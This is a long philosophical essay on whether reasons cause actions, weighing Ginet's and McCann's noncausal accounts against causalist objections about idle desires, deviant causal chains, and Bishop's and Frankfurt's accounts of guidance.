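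By 2016 Ginet's wording was shorter. In the sentence Anton quotes, a person did something in order to satisfy a desire if, while doing it, she "intended of that action that it contribute to satisfying their desire". This wording doesn't mention a prior desire or remembering it. The omission may only be an abbreviation, but the shorter wording suits cases where the desire arises during the action, and it avoids the question of whether memory is causal.

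Both wordings still require an intention about a desire, but people who fetch their glasses are usually thinking about the glasses rather than their desire for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that the woman might act on her desire even if she intends only to retrieve her glasses. This isn't a counterexample to a sufficient condition, but it is a problem for the way Ginet excludes the wish to wake the friend. If lacking an intention about a desire always meant not acting on that desire, a woman who intended only to retrieve her glasses wouldn't be acting on her desire for them. The natural remedy is to let the simpler intention count. Capraru describes Ginet's view this way, saying that Amelie travels to Chicago for the sake of seeing Carol if she intends to meet Carol by travelling there.

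Ginet's 2016 paper also discusses the worry that his condition may not hold widely enough. To refute the claim that every reason explanation is causal, he needs only one true reason explanation that isn't. But he believes that responsible actions are uncaused, and he would like to think there are many of them. He therefore needs noncausal explanations for all the responsible actions that people do for reasons, including those they hardly think about. A driver who has signalled at the same corner every day for ten years may be thinking only about the song on the radio as his hand moves. Ginet could say that the driver still intends the movement to let others know he is turning, since people can intend things without attending to them. If the driver has no such intention, Ginet must find another noncausal explanation, or accept that the driver either signalled for no reason or isn't responsible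 for signalling.

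## Is the intention enough? The desire that does no work

Suppose the driver with the song on his mind does intend his arm to signal the turn. Causalists think he could intend this, and want to signal, but still be raising his arm for some other reason. They usually make the point with Ginet's own example of the woman who goes into her sleeping friend's room.

Mele (1992), in *Springs of Action*, called his final chapter "An Unsuccessful Brief Against 'Causalism'", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will cites that chapter for the objection. As she goes in, she remembers having wanted her glasses and intends her going in to help her get them, as Ginet requires. But her desire for them plays no part in getting her through the door. Her wish to wake her friend does that, and she is fully aware of the wish. We can set out the argument like this:

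1. The woman meets both of Ginet's conditions with respect to her glasses.
2. Her desire for the glasses does nothing to bring about her going in, while her desire to wake her friend does.
3. If a desire does nothing to bring about an action, the agent does not act because of that desire.
4. So she does not go in because she wants her glasses.
5. So a person can meet Ginet's conditions when the explanation is false, and the conditions are not sufficient.

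Ginet rejects premise 3. He can't easily object to how the first two premises describe the case, because he says himself that his conditions don't entail a causal connection between the desire and the action, so they should be able to hold without one.

Premise 3 is very close to causalism itself, so a causalist who just asserts it is assuming what Ginet denies. But the causalist may instead ask us to look at the case with no theory in mind and notice that she doesn't seem to be going in for her glasses, and then offer premise 3 as the best explanation of that judgement. This is the better way to use the case, but it works only if people who aren't already causalists share the judgement and make it because the desire is idle.

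### The exchange between Clarke and Ginet

Randolph Clarke defended the demand behind premise 3 in a 2003 book on theories of free will. *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes him as holding that explaining an action by reasons requires "a certain sort of causal connection" between having the reasons and acting.

Clarke makes the same demand of agent-causal theories, on which the person herself, rather than events or states in her, causes her free actions. Suppose the woman causes her own going in, intending it to get her the glasses, while her desire for them causes nothing. Clarke thinks a theory on which the agent is the *only* cause can't explain how she acts for a reason, any more than Ginet's can. He proposes that a free action has two causes, the agent and her having certain reasons, and that neither is enough without the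 other. The reviewer replies that such an agent would act only "partly for reasons". This doesn't seem right. A fire may need both a dropped match and dry grass, but it is still simply true that it started because somebody dropped a match.

In *Because She Wanted To* (2010), Clarke argued that Ginet's 2008 defence of his account does not adequately address its main problems. In 2016 Ginet called Clarke's criticism "trenchant" but kept his account and replied to Clarke's latest objections.

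Ginet could concede the idle-desire case to the causalists, because he rejects causalism only for free actions. The woman's wish to wake her friend causes her to go in, and since Ginet thinks that free actions have no causes, he must say that she doesn't go in freely. His claim would then be only that his conditions are sufficient when nothing causes the action.

This would be an awkward retreat. If her friend wakes and she says that she came in for her glasses, he wants to know what she was after, not whether her movements had causes, and he can understand her without a view about free will. On the restricted account, though, the same remembered desire and intention would make her statement true if nothing caused her to go in, and might not if something did. The retreat does show that causalists have chosen a case that suits them, and they should also consider one in which nothing causes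 her to go in.

### When the intention does the work

The case leaves open whether the woman's *intention* has any effect. Suppose it does, so that she goes in because she intends to get the glasses by going in, although her desire for them has no effect. The desire can't have produced the intention, because then it would have indirectly helped cause her to go in. The intention must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from a hypnotist.

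It seems natural to say that this woman is going in to get her glasses, but less natural to say that she is going in because of the desire for them that she has had since lunch. A causalist can accept both judgements. Davidson counted even passing urges as pro attitudes, so the causalist can say that the hypnotist gave her a new pro attitude towards getting the glasses, and that this one moved her. Ginet has to accept the slightly odd, but hardly absurd, result that the desire from lunchtime also explains her going in, since she remembers it and intends to satisfy it.

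A noncausalist might welcome this version of the case. Capraru considers one who holds that intentions cause actions but reasons don't. On this view, people's actions usually fit their reasons because people form intentions in the light of their reasons, and those intentions produce the actions. Capraru answers that "in the light of" is a metaphor. If it means that reasons cause intentions, then reasons cause actions by way of intentions. If it doesn't, the noncausalist still needs to explain why people's intentions fit their reasons so well. She could say that forming an intention in the light of a reason is the exercise of a rational ability and not a kind of causation, but she would then have to explain what that exercise is. Ginet couldn't adopt this position for free actions, because if they have no causes, intentions don't cause them.

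### When the intention is idle too

Now suppose that the woman intends her going in to get her the glasses, but this intention does nothing. Her wish for company moves her to go in, and she would have gone in exactly as she did without the intention. Ginet's account is least plausible here. It implies that she is going in for her glasses, so it counts a desire that did nothing as her reason. Since she doesn't intend to wake her friend, it also implies that she is not going in to wake him, so the desire that moved her is not her reason.

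Causalists can say that she acts on neither desire, so they don't have to say that she is going in to wake him. They think someone acts on a desire only if it causes the action in the right way, and her wish to wake him may not do so if it takes her into the room without her intending to fulfil it. The objection succeeds if she isn't acting on her desire for the glasses.

People sometimes act on one desire while sincerely citing another. Fritts imagines telling someone that she is buying eggs because she is making omelettes for dinner. She does plan to make omelettes, and she believes that this is why she is going to the egg stand. In fact she is going because she is romantically interested in the person who runs it. Fritts says that the omelettes are not her reason, and since she is a noncausalist, her judgment doesn't come from a commitment to causalism.

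Ginet could reply that Fritts describes a mistaken *belief*, since someone who can be wrong about why she is going to the egg stand can presumably also be wrong about what she intends by going. Perhaps she intends only to see the seller, and the omelettes are an excuse. But if she does cook the omelettes that evening and would have been annoyed to come home without eggs, it is hard to deny that she intended the trip to get her some. Ginet would then have to count the omelettes among her reasons, alongside the seller if she also intended to see the seller. Many people might describe her that way, so the example is not a strong objection to Ginet. It does show that one can reject sincere explanations of this kind without being a causalist.

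### When nothing causes the action

In a version of the case without the wish for company, the woman wants her glasses, remembers wanting them, and intends her going in as a way to get them. She goes in, but nothing causes her to. If Ginet is right, free actions done for a reason are often like this, whereas a causalist has to say that she goes in for no reason.

That verdict is much less compelling than the one on the original case. The desire for the glasses is idle in both cases, so the original judgement must rest partly on the rival desire. Once we know that she went in because she wanted company, we already have an explanation, and the glasses look like an afterthought. Without a rival desire, her intention is the only thing left that could explain why she is there.

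Causalists may suspect that we are imagining the case badly. People aren't used to thinking about actions without causes, and the scene would look just like an ordinary case in which a woman's desire for her glasses causes her to fetch them. We may be imagining that the desire has its usual effect even as we say that it has none. This suspicion has some merit, and it is a reason not to put much weight on the case. But it also applies to the causalist's own example, in which we have to imagine someone who sincerely intends to get her glasses by going in, but whose intention has no effect on anything.

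### When both desires contribute

Suppose that both desires help cause her to go in, although she intends only to get the glasses by doing so. Perhaps her wish for company made her think of her friend, then of his room, and then of the glasses she had left there. The wish is then one of the causes of her going in, but she isn't going in for his company. Ginet's account gets this right easily, whereas a causalist has to say that the wish didn't cause her action in the right way.

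But the wish may have contributed more directly. Perhaps she would have left the glasses until morning if she hadn't also wanted her friend to wake up. A causalist will probably say that she is going in partly for company, and that if she says she only came in for her glasses, she is not being quite honest, perhaps with herself. Ginet must say that her statement is true as long as she doesn't intend to wake him. Here the causalist's description seems more accurate. It also allows for degrees, since she may be going in mainly for the glasses and a little for the company. It is less clear that an intention to wake him can come in degrees.

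Yet causation alone doesn't provide these degrees, because both desires are causes. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, a dissertation that argues against causalism, holds that a causalist can explain why someone acted on one reason rather than another only by adding the notion of motivational strength, and that this undermines Davidson's argument. The case of the two contributing desires gives the first claim some support, since a causalist who wants to say "mainly for the glasses" has to compare how much each desire contributed. But this need not damage causalism. If we can measure a desire's strength without relying on which desire prevailed, a causalist who appeals to strength only adds a detail that the slogan "reasons are causes" left out.

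### Does the intuition assume causalism?

Capraru suggests that when we explain an action by a reason, we may be saying both that the reason makes sense of the action or gives it a purpose, and that it *somehow* accounts for how the action came about. Because "somehow" is unspecific, one could accept this without supposing that the reason is a cause. Capraru is a causalist, but thinks that the ordinary concept of a reason explanation might be no more specific than that.

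This describes well what seems wrong in the idle-desire case. The glasses make sense of the woman's going in but don't seem to account for it, and one doesn't have to be a causalist to notice this. To reach premise 3, however, we need the further claim that only a cause can account for how an action came about. A noncausalist who believes in irreducible goals will deny that claim. On this view, the woman might go in for the sake of the glasses in a sense that no causal story captures. The example as stated doesn't rule this out, because it stipulates only that the desire causes nothing.

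The case is a bigger problem for Ginet, because his account connects the desire to the action only through an accompanying intention. He has to say either that the intention accounts for the action without causing it, or that a reason explanation doesn't need anything that accounts for the action. The case is therefore clearer evidence against the view that an accompanying intention is enough than for a causal account.

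On one compromise view, the idle-desire case never arises in practice. A noncausalist could accept that the reasons people act on always help cause their actions, but hold that something else, such as an intention, makes them the reasons people act on. Capraru calls this "accidental causalism". He objects that its defenders would have to explain why the intention is always present when a reason helps cause the action, and that until they do, we should conclude that causation determines which reasons people act on.

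If a desire usually causes an action by first leading the agent to form an intention, we should expect to find the desire and the intention together, because the intention is one stage in the causal process. This leaves open which of them makes the reason the one the agent acted on. It doesn't help Ginet with free actions, but a milder noncausalist could accept that desires move people and still think Ginet was right about intentions.

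### Carrying out the intention

Hugh McCann, a noncausalist, also denies that Ginet's conditions are sufficient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a person can have an intention of the sort Ginet describes and fail to carry it out. He means that the person's action doesn't execute the intention at all, not that it executes it unsuccessfully, as the woman's would if her friend had moved the glasses.

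In a variant of the ringing phone example, the woman is hurrying into the room to silence her friend's phone. As she crosses the threshold, she remembers that she wanted her glasses and thinks she may as well pick them up while she's in there. She now seems to intend that going in will help satisfy that earlier desire. But she is going in because of the phone, and will just collect the glasses since she is going in anyway. Cases like this are common.

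Ginet might say that the glasses become one of her reasons from the moment she thinks of them, just as Al might start mowing for convenience and continue out of spite. That would be plausible if the phone stopped ringing and she kept going, but less so if the phone is still ringing and she would take the same two steps whether or not she had thought of the glasses.

Ginet would do better to deny that she has the right intention. He could say that she intends to *take advantage* of going in, and that the action she intends to get her the glasses is a further one, picking them up. The distinction is real, since someone who is in town to see the dentist and buys a loaf of bread didn't go into town for bread, even if the idea of buying it occurred to them on the bus. But the obvious way to explain the distinction is that the glasses had something to do with her going in if she went in for them,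 and didn't if she only took advantage of going in. A causalist will say that the glasses helped to cause her going in. McCann doesn't have to say that, but he does have to say that her going in carries out the intention, which requires more than having the intention while she goes in.

McCann's own theory leaves no such gap in the case of decisions. According to the 2012 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he holds that making a decision intrinsically involves intending to make that very decision. If someone decides to go in, she intends to decide to go in. Her intending to decide is neither part of what she decides nor a second intention alongside her intention to go in. On this view, a decision is by its nature something a person means to be doing, so she can't make one while failing to carry out her intention to make it.

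But she can decide to go in and then stay in the corridor. Or she can decide to go in for her glasses, get distracted, and go in ten minutes later because she hears the phone. McCann needs to explain what makes her going in count as carrying out her decision, just as Ginet needs to explain this for the concurrent intention. Causalists can answer that the intention starts and steers her movements.

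### Does she have to think about her own desire?

The intention Ginet requires is about a *desire*, so it is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a second-order attitude, an attitude about another of one's own attitudes. People who fetch their glasses may have no such intention. A two-year-old is a clearer case. She crosses the room to get a ball because she wants it, but she may not yet be able to think about her desires. Since Ginet offers his conditions only as sufficient, he could look for a different condition that covers her. But it would be odd if one thing made the explanation true of the child and something quite different made it true of her father when he fetched the same ball.

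Letting a simple intention to get the glasses count still seems the best response, but it removes the reference to a desire, which tied the action to the particular desire that the explanation cites. Suppose that the woman wants her glasses so that she can read, and also because she is afraid that her friend will tread on them. If we know only that she intends to get the glasses, we can't tell which of these reasons she is acting on. Ginet can deal with this by adding the woman's further purpose. She intends to get her glasses and, by getting them, to be able to read. Her goals can then tie the action to the desire that the explanation cites.

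An accompanying intention can't always settle which desire a person acted on. Suppose a woman wanted her glasses for reading at lunchtime, forgot about them, and wanted them for the same purpose in the evening. If she then gets them, intending to read, her intention fits both desires equally well. A causalist can still say that only the evening desire moved her. But a friend who asks why she got them is unlikely to care which of two identical desires she was acting on, and it may not be a serious defect in a theory that it leaves this open.

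Requiring only that the woman intend to get her glasses has a more important drawback, because it makes it easier to describe cases in which her earlier desire plays no part in what she does. On the original wording, she at least has that desire in mind and is trying to satisfy it. On the new wording, the desire and the action may be connected only in that they concern the same glasses. Ginet could keep the requirement that she remember the desire, but the two-year-old may not meet it. Or he could say that anyone who intends to get her glasses thereby wants them, so that a suitable desire is always present. Then "she went in because she wanted her glasses" would be true whenever she went in intending to get them. That may be all that people usually mean by it, but it would no longer explain her action by a desire she already had, which is the kind of explanation Ginet set out to account for.

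### Reasons for forming the intention

The threat of an endless regress of intentions arose because the woman's intention has reasons of its own. Ginet and McCann both try to stop the regress for decisions by making the reason part of what the agent decides.

On McCann's account, a person decides for a certain reason if and only if she is aware of the reason, she forms an intention in an act that is intrinsically intentional, and the content of the intention reflects the goals that the reason presents. *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism* (Widerker and Schnall 2015) adopts an account of this kind and illustrates it with a man who wants to see his mother. He decides to travel to New York *in order to see his mother*, not simply to travel to New York. Asking whether he meant to decide doesn't restart the regress, because on McCann's view deciding is already something that a person means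 to do.

McCann's account works for decisions, but people acquire many intentions without deciding anything. Widerker and Schnall distinguish actively forming an intention, which they count as an act, from acquiring one passively. The driver who signals at the same corner every day probably acquires his intention passively, and the account doesn't cover him.

Ginet's conditions are for explaining actions, so if passively acquiring an intention isn't an action, they don't require an intention about it. The driver can still have a reason for intending to signal, just as someone can have a reason for believing that it will rain without having intended to form that belief. So the regress doesn't seem to be a serious threat to Ginet. It shows that his account of actions can't explain everything that people have reasons for, but he never claimed that it could.

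McCann's account still faces the problem of the idle desire, but one step earlier, at the decision. Suppose the woman's desire for her glasses plays no part in bringing about her decision, although what she decides is to go in for the sake of getting them. Causalists will deny that she decides for that reason. Their objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry put it in 2012, is that one does not "make it so just by intending it to be so".

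A politician who has taken a donor's money might solemnly resolve to vote for a bill for the sake of the nation's farmers. If the money was what moved him, mentioning the farmers in his resolution doesn't make them his reason. McCann could answer that the politician has only recited something to himself, and that a phrase running through someone's head isn't the content of an intention. That seems right about many politicians, but then something other than the phrase must determine whether the vote is really for the sake of the farmers. To find out, we would probably ask whether he would change his vote on learning that the bill would ruin them. A causalist will say that if he would, it is because his concern for them is helping to produce the vote. McCann can accept the test without accepting that explanation, but he would have to offer another.

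The other difficulty, which Mele raises, is that someone who takes a job for a dozen reasons can hardly have included all twelve in what she decided. McCann might say that she decides to take the job for the sake of *the advantages she has been considering*, which would cover them all. But suppose she also noticed that the job would annoy her former boss, counted this as an advantage, and then set it aside as unworthy of her. It was one of the advantages she had been considering, but not one of her reasons. A general description can't distinguish it from the twelve reasons she acted on, and the account was supposed to distinguish the reasons someone acted on from those she didn't.

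McCann could add that she decides for the sake of the advantages *she hasn't set aside*. This rules out annoying the boss, but it relies on a distinction between considerations she allowed to count in her decision and those she didn't. A causalist will ask what "allowed to count" means if it has nothing to do with what led her to decide. Or he could follow Ginet and treat his condition as sufficient but not necessary. Any reason in the content of her intention would then be one for which she decides, but there may be others. He would need a separate account of those, and they may be most of her reasons in a decision like this one.

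Causalists can say that all twelve considerations were reasons for which she took the job if they all helped cause her decision, whether or not any of them was part of what she decided. But they can't count every way a consideration might help cause a decision. If the salary is so high that it flusters her and she blurts out "yes" before she has thought about it, the salary helps cause her acceptance, but she doesn't accept the job for the salary.

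## From cause to control: deviant causal chains and guidance

Davidson's climber resembles the woman who is so flustered by the salary that she blurts out "yes." In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would free him from the weight and the danger. His wish unnerves him so much that he loses his grip, but he never chooses to loosen it and doesn't do so intentionally.

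The climber didn't let go in order to do anything. Yet if a reason explained any behaviour it both favoured and caused, he would have let go in order to save himself. His case involves what philosophers call a deviant causal chain, in which a reason causes the behaviour it favours, but in such a way that the behaviour is not an intentional action.

Davidson considers requiring that the belief and the want first make the climber want to loosen his hold then and there, but he thinks this only replaces one question with two: how the first want led to the second, and how the second moved his hand. The second want might also unnerve him. Replacing it with an intention doesn't help either, because a man can decide to let go, be appalled at himself, and lose his grip before he has started to carry out his decision.

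Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalise it. In *Intending* (1978) he said only that they must cause it "in the right way", and admitted in a note that in 1963 he had expected to define this phrase without circularity. He kept the causal theory because he thought people's freedom to act could be a causal power that nobody can fully define.

Löhrer objects that "in the right way" is a normative phrase, with no place in a scientific account of causes. One thing causes another or it doesn't, Löhrer argues, and a chain can deviate only from a course that somebody intended or expected. This is a fair complaint about the phrase, but the phrase stands in for a missing description. A causalist who could describe the climber's causal route and the ordinary one without words like "right" or "deviant" would no longer need it.

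### Two places where a chain can go wrong

Davidson's essay also gives an example he credits to Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case from Roderick Chisholm, in which a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him for his money. On the way he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle.

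The gunman aims and fires, and the nephew drives a car, so both perform actions. The causal chain deviates between those actions and the intended results, which philosophers call consequential deviance. In the climber's case, the chain deviates earlier, between his intention or desire and the movement of his hand. This is called basic deviance because he doesn't perform even a basic action.

Consequential deviance is less of a problem for an account of reason explanation than cases like the climber's. The gunman pulled the trigger in order to kill his victim, and this explanation is true regardless of what the pigs did afterwards. The nephew was on the road in order to kill his uncle, although he didn't run him over for that reason. But the climber performed no action for a reason to explain, so a theory that implies otherwise is wrong from the start.

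To deal with the pigs, David Armstrong suggested that events must roughly follow the course the agent had reasoned they would: the trigger fires the gun, the bullet enters the victim's body, and the victim dies. Mele and Moser later required that the agent follow an action plan contained in her intention. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that this changes the example, because intending to shoot a person dead by hitting her in the chest is more specific than simply intending to shoot her dead. The objection seems overstated, since most people who mean to shoot someone dead assume that the bullet will kill the victim, even if they would never mention it.

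Di Nucci has a better argument, in which Ian plans exactly where his bullet will strike Jen. An invisible superhero seizes the bullet in flight and steers it to that spot. The killing matches Ian's plan exactly, but he didn't control the shot, and the superhero seems to be the one who killed Jen. Adding detail about the bullet's path would not exclude this case. Ian's plan could specify that nobody else is to interfere, but Di Nucci points out that this would make control part of the plan, as something an intentional killing requires.

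### Mele's agents who can't be moved by nerves

A more direct way to deal with the climber is to stop his nervousness from moving him. Löhrer describes Mele's imagined "Promethean" agents, who have a mechanism implanted in their brains that does this. When one of them intends to do something at once, the intention prompts command signals in the cortex, which become signals to particular muscles. If nervousness prompts the command signals instead, the mechanism stops them there and no muscle moves. A Promethean climber may be horrified by what he intends, but his horror can't open his hand. If his intention does lead to his hand's opening, it does so some other way.

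George Wilson, Sehon and Löhrer reply that nervous people often act intentionally. Someone sitting an exam or running a race may even need the excitement that comes from intending to do her best. A theory that allowed no nervousness between an intention and an action would fail to count some of people's most deliberate actions as intentional.

Mele has a partial answer. The exam candidate's nerves may sharpen her mind without moving her pen, and Promethean agents can presumably be as nervous as anyone while they write. A sprinter is a harder case. Suppose her intention to win sets her heart pounding, and her nerves help to fire her legs, so that she leaves the blocks slightly sooner than she would have if calm. Her nerves are part of how the intention moves her, and she is still running on purpose, but the Promethean mechanism might have prevented her from starting.

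The sprinter is nervous too, but unlike the climber, who loses control of his hand, she still controls her legs once she has started moving. She keeps to her lane, and she would pull up if she heard the signal for a false start. A cramp or a fit of laughter can spoil a movement just as nerves can, and a causalist who tried to exclude each such cause in turn would never finish. Mele's agents may still show that a causal description could be enough for beings built in a certain way. But people aren't built that way, so a causalist has to say what control is to account for human action.

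### Movements that are sensitive to what the agent intends

Christopher Peacocke suggested part of an answer in 1979, and John Bishop developed it in *Natural Agency* (1989). *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (Aguilar 2020) treats Bishop's theory as the best-developed causalist account of control and divides it into three conditions. The first, sensitivity, requires that how the agent moves depend in detail on what she intends.

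If the climber had intended to pay out ten centimetres of rope, or to let go with only his left hand, the same jolt of nerves would still have opened both his hands and released the whole rope. But a calm climber lowering a friend to a ledge pays out ten centimetres if she intends ten and twenty if she intends twenty, so her movements, unlike his, vary with the content of her intention.

Some kinds of dependence on content are not enough to make a movement an action. Markus Schlosser proposed that an intention must cause the movement *in virtue of* its content. He thought that the climber's nervousness breaks this connection because nervousness has no content. Di Nucci replies that the climber grows nervous because of what he intends. If he had intended to have a pint after the climb, he would have stayed calm and kept his grip, so the content does help to explain why his hand opened.

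This is a good reply to Schlosser, but it doesn't affect the more detailed kind of sensitivity. The content of the climber's intention matters only because it alarms him. If he had intended to cut the rope or kick the other man off the ledge, his hand might have opened in the same way. The calm climber's intention, by contrast, determines both whether her hand moves and how far.

Sensitivity still isn't enough for control. If another person read a woman's intention off her brain and worked her muscles to match it, her movements would be sensitive to her intention, but she wouldn't be controlling them. Sensitivity at the start also doesn't guarantee control throughout the movement. Someone may start to lower a tray exactly as she meant to and then lose all feeling in her arm.

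### Causes that keep working

Bishop's second condition is that the intention must remain a cause throughout the action. He thought this sustained causation, more than sensitivity, "will form the nub of agent-control". The third condition, feedback, explains how an intention can sustain a movement without being a peculiar kind of cause.

Bishop's model is a servosystem, a system that uses information about its output to keep that output within a certain range. Cruise control, for example, detects when a car slows down on a hill and feeds the engine more fuel. On Bishop's account, when someone forms an intention to make a basic movement, her motor system temporarily becomes a servosystem for producing that movement. The intention sustains the movement by playing the appropriate part in the system.

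Aguilar asks what receives the feedback. An intention, as philosophers usually conceive of it, can't process information and send corrections. If some part of the servosystem does this, we can ask how that part works, and a regress threatens. Bishop sometimes refers to the agent's "central mental processes" instead, but doesn't explain what they are. Aguilar suspects that they stand in for the agent herself, whose control the theory was supposed to explain in simpler terms.

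The threatened regress doesn't seem very serious. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms and breaks a circuit, and nothing else has to read the strip. The motor system is much more complicated, but it may also work without an inner observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model on which the system uses copies of its own commands to predict how the body will move. It compares the prediction with the intended movement and with sensory feedback, and adjusts the movement when they differ. The suspicion about the agent is harder to answer, because a mechanism in a person's body can correct a movement that she isn't making.

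Aguilar also sees a problem with the content of the intention. If it specifies a movement exactly, a corrected movement is no longer the one the agent intended. If it is loose enough to allow corrections, it doesn't seem to explain why the movement is so precise. Often an intention can specify the goal exactly and leave the route open. A woman who intends to put her hand on her glasses has a definite place in mind but may not care how her hand gets there. Separating goal from route helps less with dancing, where the dancer intends the movements themselves.

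A further problem is that some actions, such as snapping one's fingers, are over too quickly for feedback to correct them. Aguilar treats such "ballistic" actions as exceptions. They don't need correction, but they are still actions, and people do them for reasons. A causalist may have to say that sensitivity is enough for a snap of the fingers, whereas crossing a room also takes sustained control, which makes the theory less tidy but fits how people move.

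### Frankfurt's coasting driver

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt objected that causal theories pick out actions by what happened beforehand. The conditions they require might therefore cease to hold "at precisely the moment when the agent commences to act", and he thought this left the theories open to cases like the climber's. For Frankfurt, what matters is whether the person is guiding the movements as they occur. His objection applies to theories that require only a triggering cause, and less clearly to Bishop's, on which the intention continues to operate throughout the action.

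Frankfurt begins with purposive behaviour, which needn't be action. Behaviour is purposive if adjustments would compensate for interference with its course, and if whatever explains the interference doesn't also explain the adjustments. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a cyclist to the left and she steers back to the right. The wind explains why she went off her line, but her steering explains why she came back. If an eddy in the same gust had blown her back, her return would not have been guided.

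A person's pupils adjust when the light fades, but she isn't doing anything. So Frankfurt asks separately what guided behaviour is and when the guidance belongs to the agent rather than to some local process in her body. He applies agency widely, even to a spider spinning its web. His account is less clear about what makes guidance a person's own, and Aguilar thinks Frankfurt is notably vague about how guidance works in the natural world.

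His best-known example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. The car's movement is still under his guidance because he is prepared to intervene and can do so more or less effectively. Guidance is therefore a readiness to correct, which can be present even when nothing needs correcting. If guiding always meant doing something to the car, explaining action by guidance would be circular, since the guiding would itself be an action that needed explaining.

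We can test this idea by changing the climber's case. His nerves loosen his grip, as before, but this time he notices the rope starting to slide while he can still tighten his hold. He sees what will happen and lets it slide. He now seems to be letting the other man fall, at least from the moment he could have stopped it. The movement began the same way in both versions, which differ in whether he could control what came next. This strongly supports Frankfurt's claim that how an action begins doesn't settle what it is.

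### Does guidance replace the causal theory?

Di Nucci argues that people find the deviant cases convincing because the agent in them lacks control. The climber doesn't control the rope, and the gunman doesn't control the pigs. Our ordinary idea of intentional action therefore seems to require control. But a movement can have the causes that the causal theory specifies without being under the agent's control, so he concludes that having those causes can't be what makes it an intentional action. He grants that this doesn't follow immediately, because a causalist might explain control itself in terms of causes, as Bishop tries to do. He thinks such attempts have failed.

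He denies that being caused by mental states with matching content is what makes something an action. He doesn't deny that actions have causes, or that guidance consists of causal mechanisms.

In 1997, Mele used the coasting driver example to defend the causal theory. He argued that the driver couldn't be satisfied with the car's speed and direction unless he had some desire or intention about how it should move. It is natural to say that the driver is coasting because he wants to, and to understand this "because" causally. In an ordinary case, he would not have been coasting if he hadn't wanted to.

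Di Nucci replies that Mele has shown only that the driver might have an intention to coast. The driver might instead intend just to get home, and leave the car alone because coasting doesn't prevent that. Not intending to stop coasting isn't the same as intending to coast, and only an actual intention could be a cause. Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions. In her example, a bystander fails to jump into the water to save a drowning child. Sartorio argues that he fails to jump in because he didn't form an intention to do so, not because he formed an intention to stay out. If the driver's coasting is likewise a failure to intervene, an intention to coast doesn't explain it.

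In reply to Sartorio, Randolph Clarke holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people who intentionally omit to do something usually intend not to do it, and that this intention plays an important causal role. That fits a man who grips the railing to keep himself from jumping in better than it fits one who just stands there. But the driver needn't be like either man. Even if he intends only to get home, that intention affects what he is ready to do. If the road forked and the car began to roll towards the wrong branch, he would turn the wheel because he wants to get home, whereas a driver who didn't care where he ended up might let it roll.

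So Di Nucci's reply succeeds against a causalist who insists on an intention to coast, but works less well against one who says that some intention of the driver's must be able to cause corrections. Di Nucci accepts that the driver may need an intention to get home to intervene, but objects that this is too general for a causalist, because neither a desire to get home nor a belief that driving will get one there is about coasting. The causalist could add that the driver believes the car is now rolling towards home. Anyone satisfied with its direction presumably believes this.

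Causalists can therefore accept guidance and treat it as a causal capacity. Frankfurt himself describes purposive behaviour as under the guidance of "an independent causal mechanism". Aguilar thinks that Frankfurt's criticisms of causalism are largely unanswered, but still finds it mysterious how anyone could guide a movement without a mechanism linking her to it. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, argues that control requires at least the ability to adjust one's behaviour when events depart from the plan. A causalist can explain this ability by saying that the agent's intentions influence what happens, but Barry thinks that a noncausalist will find it harder to explain.

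But appealing to guidance in this way changes what causalists are committed to. Davidson said that the reason caused the action. While the car rolls down an empty hill, gravity is moving it, not the driver's readiness to brake. The driver's monitoring of its course is a causal process, but it affects the car only when something goes wrong. Similarly, an intention guides a movement if it would cause corrections when they were needed, which doesn't imply that it produced the movement. A causalist who relies on guidance therefore has to allow that a reason can explain behaviour it would have corrected but didn't start.

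### How Ginet's account deals with the same cases

Noncausalists have often treated deviant chains as a problem for causalists, and Ginet seems to handle the climber case correctly. His conditions apply to actions, and on his view an action begins with an event that seems to the agent to be her own doing. The slipping of the climber's hand presumably doesn't seem that way to him. He also doesn't intend this slipping to rid him of the other man. Barry concedes the same about a similar case, in which a woman means to wave her cat off a windowsill, but the thought of its temper makes her hand shake, and the shaking scares the cat away.

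He thinks that other cases trouble Ginet. Andy is a terrible basketball player who thinks he is good. He flings the ball wildly, intending by this very throw to make a free throw. An onlooker collapses with laughter and falls against the switch of a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Andy doesn't make the free throw intentionally, although he had the intention that Ginet requires and the ball went in. But Ginet's condition was for explaining the throw, and Andy did throw the ball in order to score. That would be true even if he had missed. The example shows that intention and success together don't make the success intentional, which Ginet can accept.

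In Barry's other case, Evan hypnotises Marti into wanting to impress him and believing that hockey tickets will do it. She buys some, intending to impress him. Barry says that she doesn't act intentionally, but this is doubtful, because she walks to the right counter and would hand back tickets for the wrong game. She controls the purchase, though not how she came to want the tickets. It seems true that she is buying them to impress Evan, and what he did to her bears more on whether she buys them freely than on whether she buys them intentionally.

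These cases don't refute Ginet, but his conditions do leave open whether the agent's intention makes any difference to how her action goes.

### A hand knocked off course

A small illustration with invented numbers shows what this difference amounts to. The woman in her sleeping friend's room is reaching in the dark for her glasses, which are on the bedside table. Her wrist strikes the lamp, and the blow knocks her hand 4 cm off course. Suppose that a control mechanism registers how far off the hand is and removes half of the error at each step. The error after *n* steps is then

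4 × (1/2)ⁿ cm,

which gives 2 cm after one step, 1 cm after two and 0.5 cm after three. After six steps it is less than a millimetre, and her fingers are on the glasses.

Now suppose that she has the same intention, but it only accompanies the movement, and nothing else corrects the movement. The error stays at 4 cm after each of the three steps, and her hand comes down beside the glasses, however strongly she intends this movement to get them.

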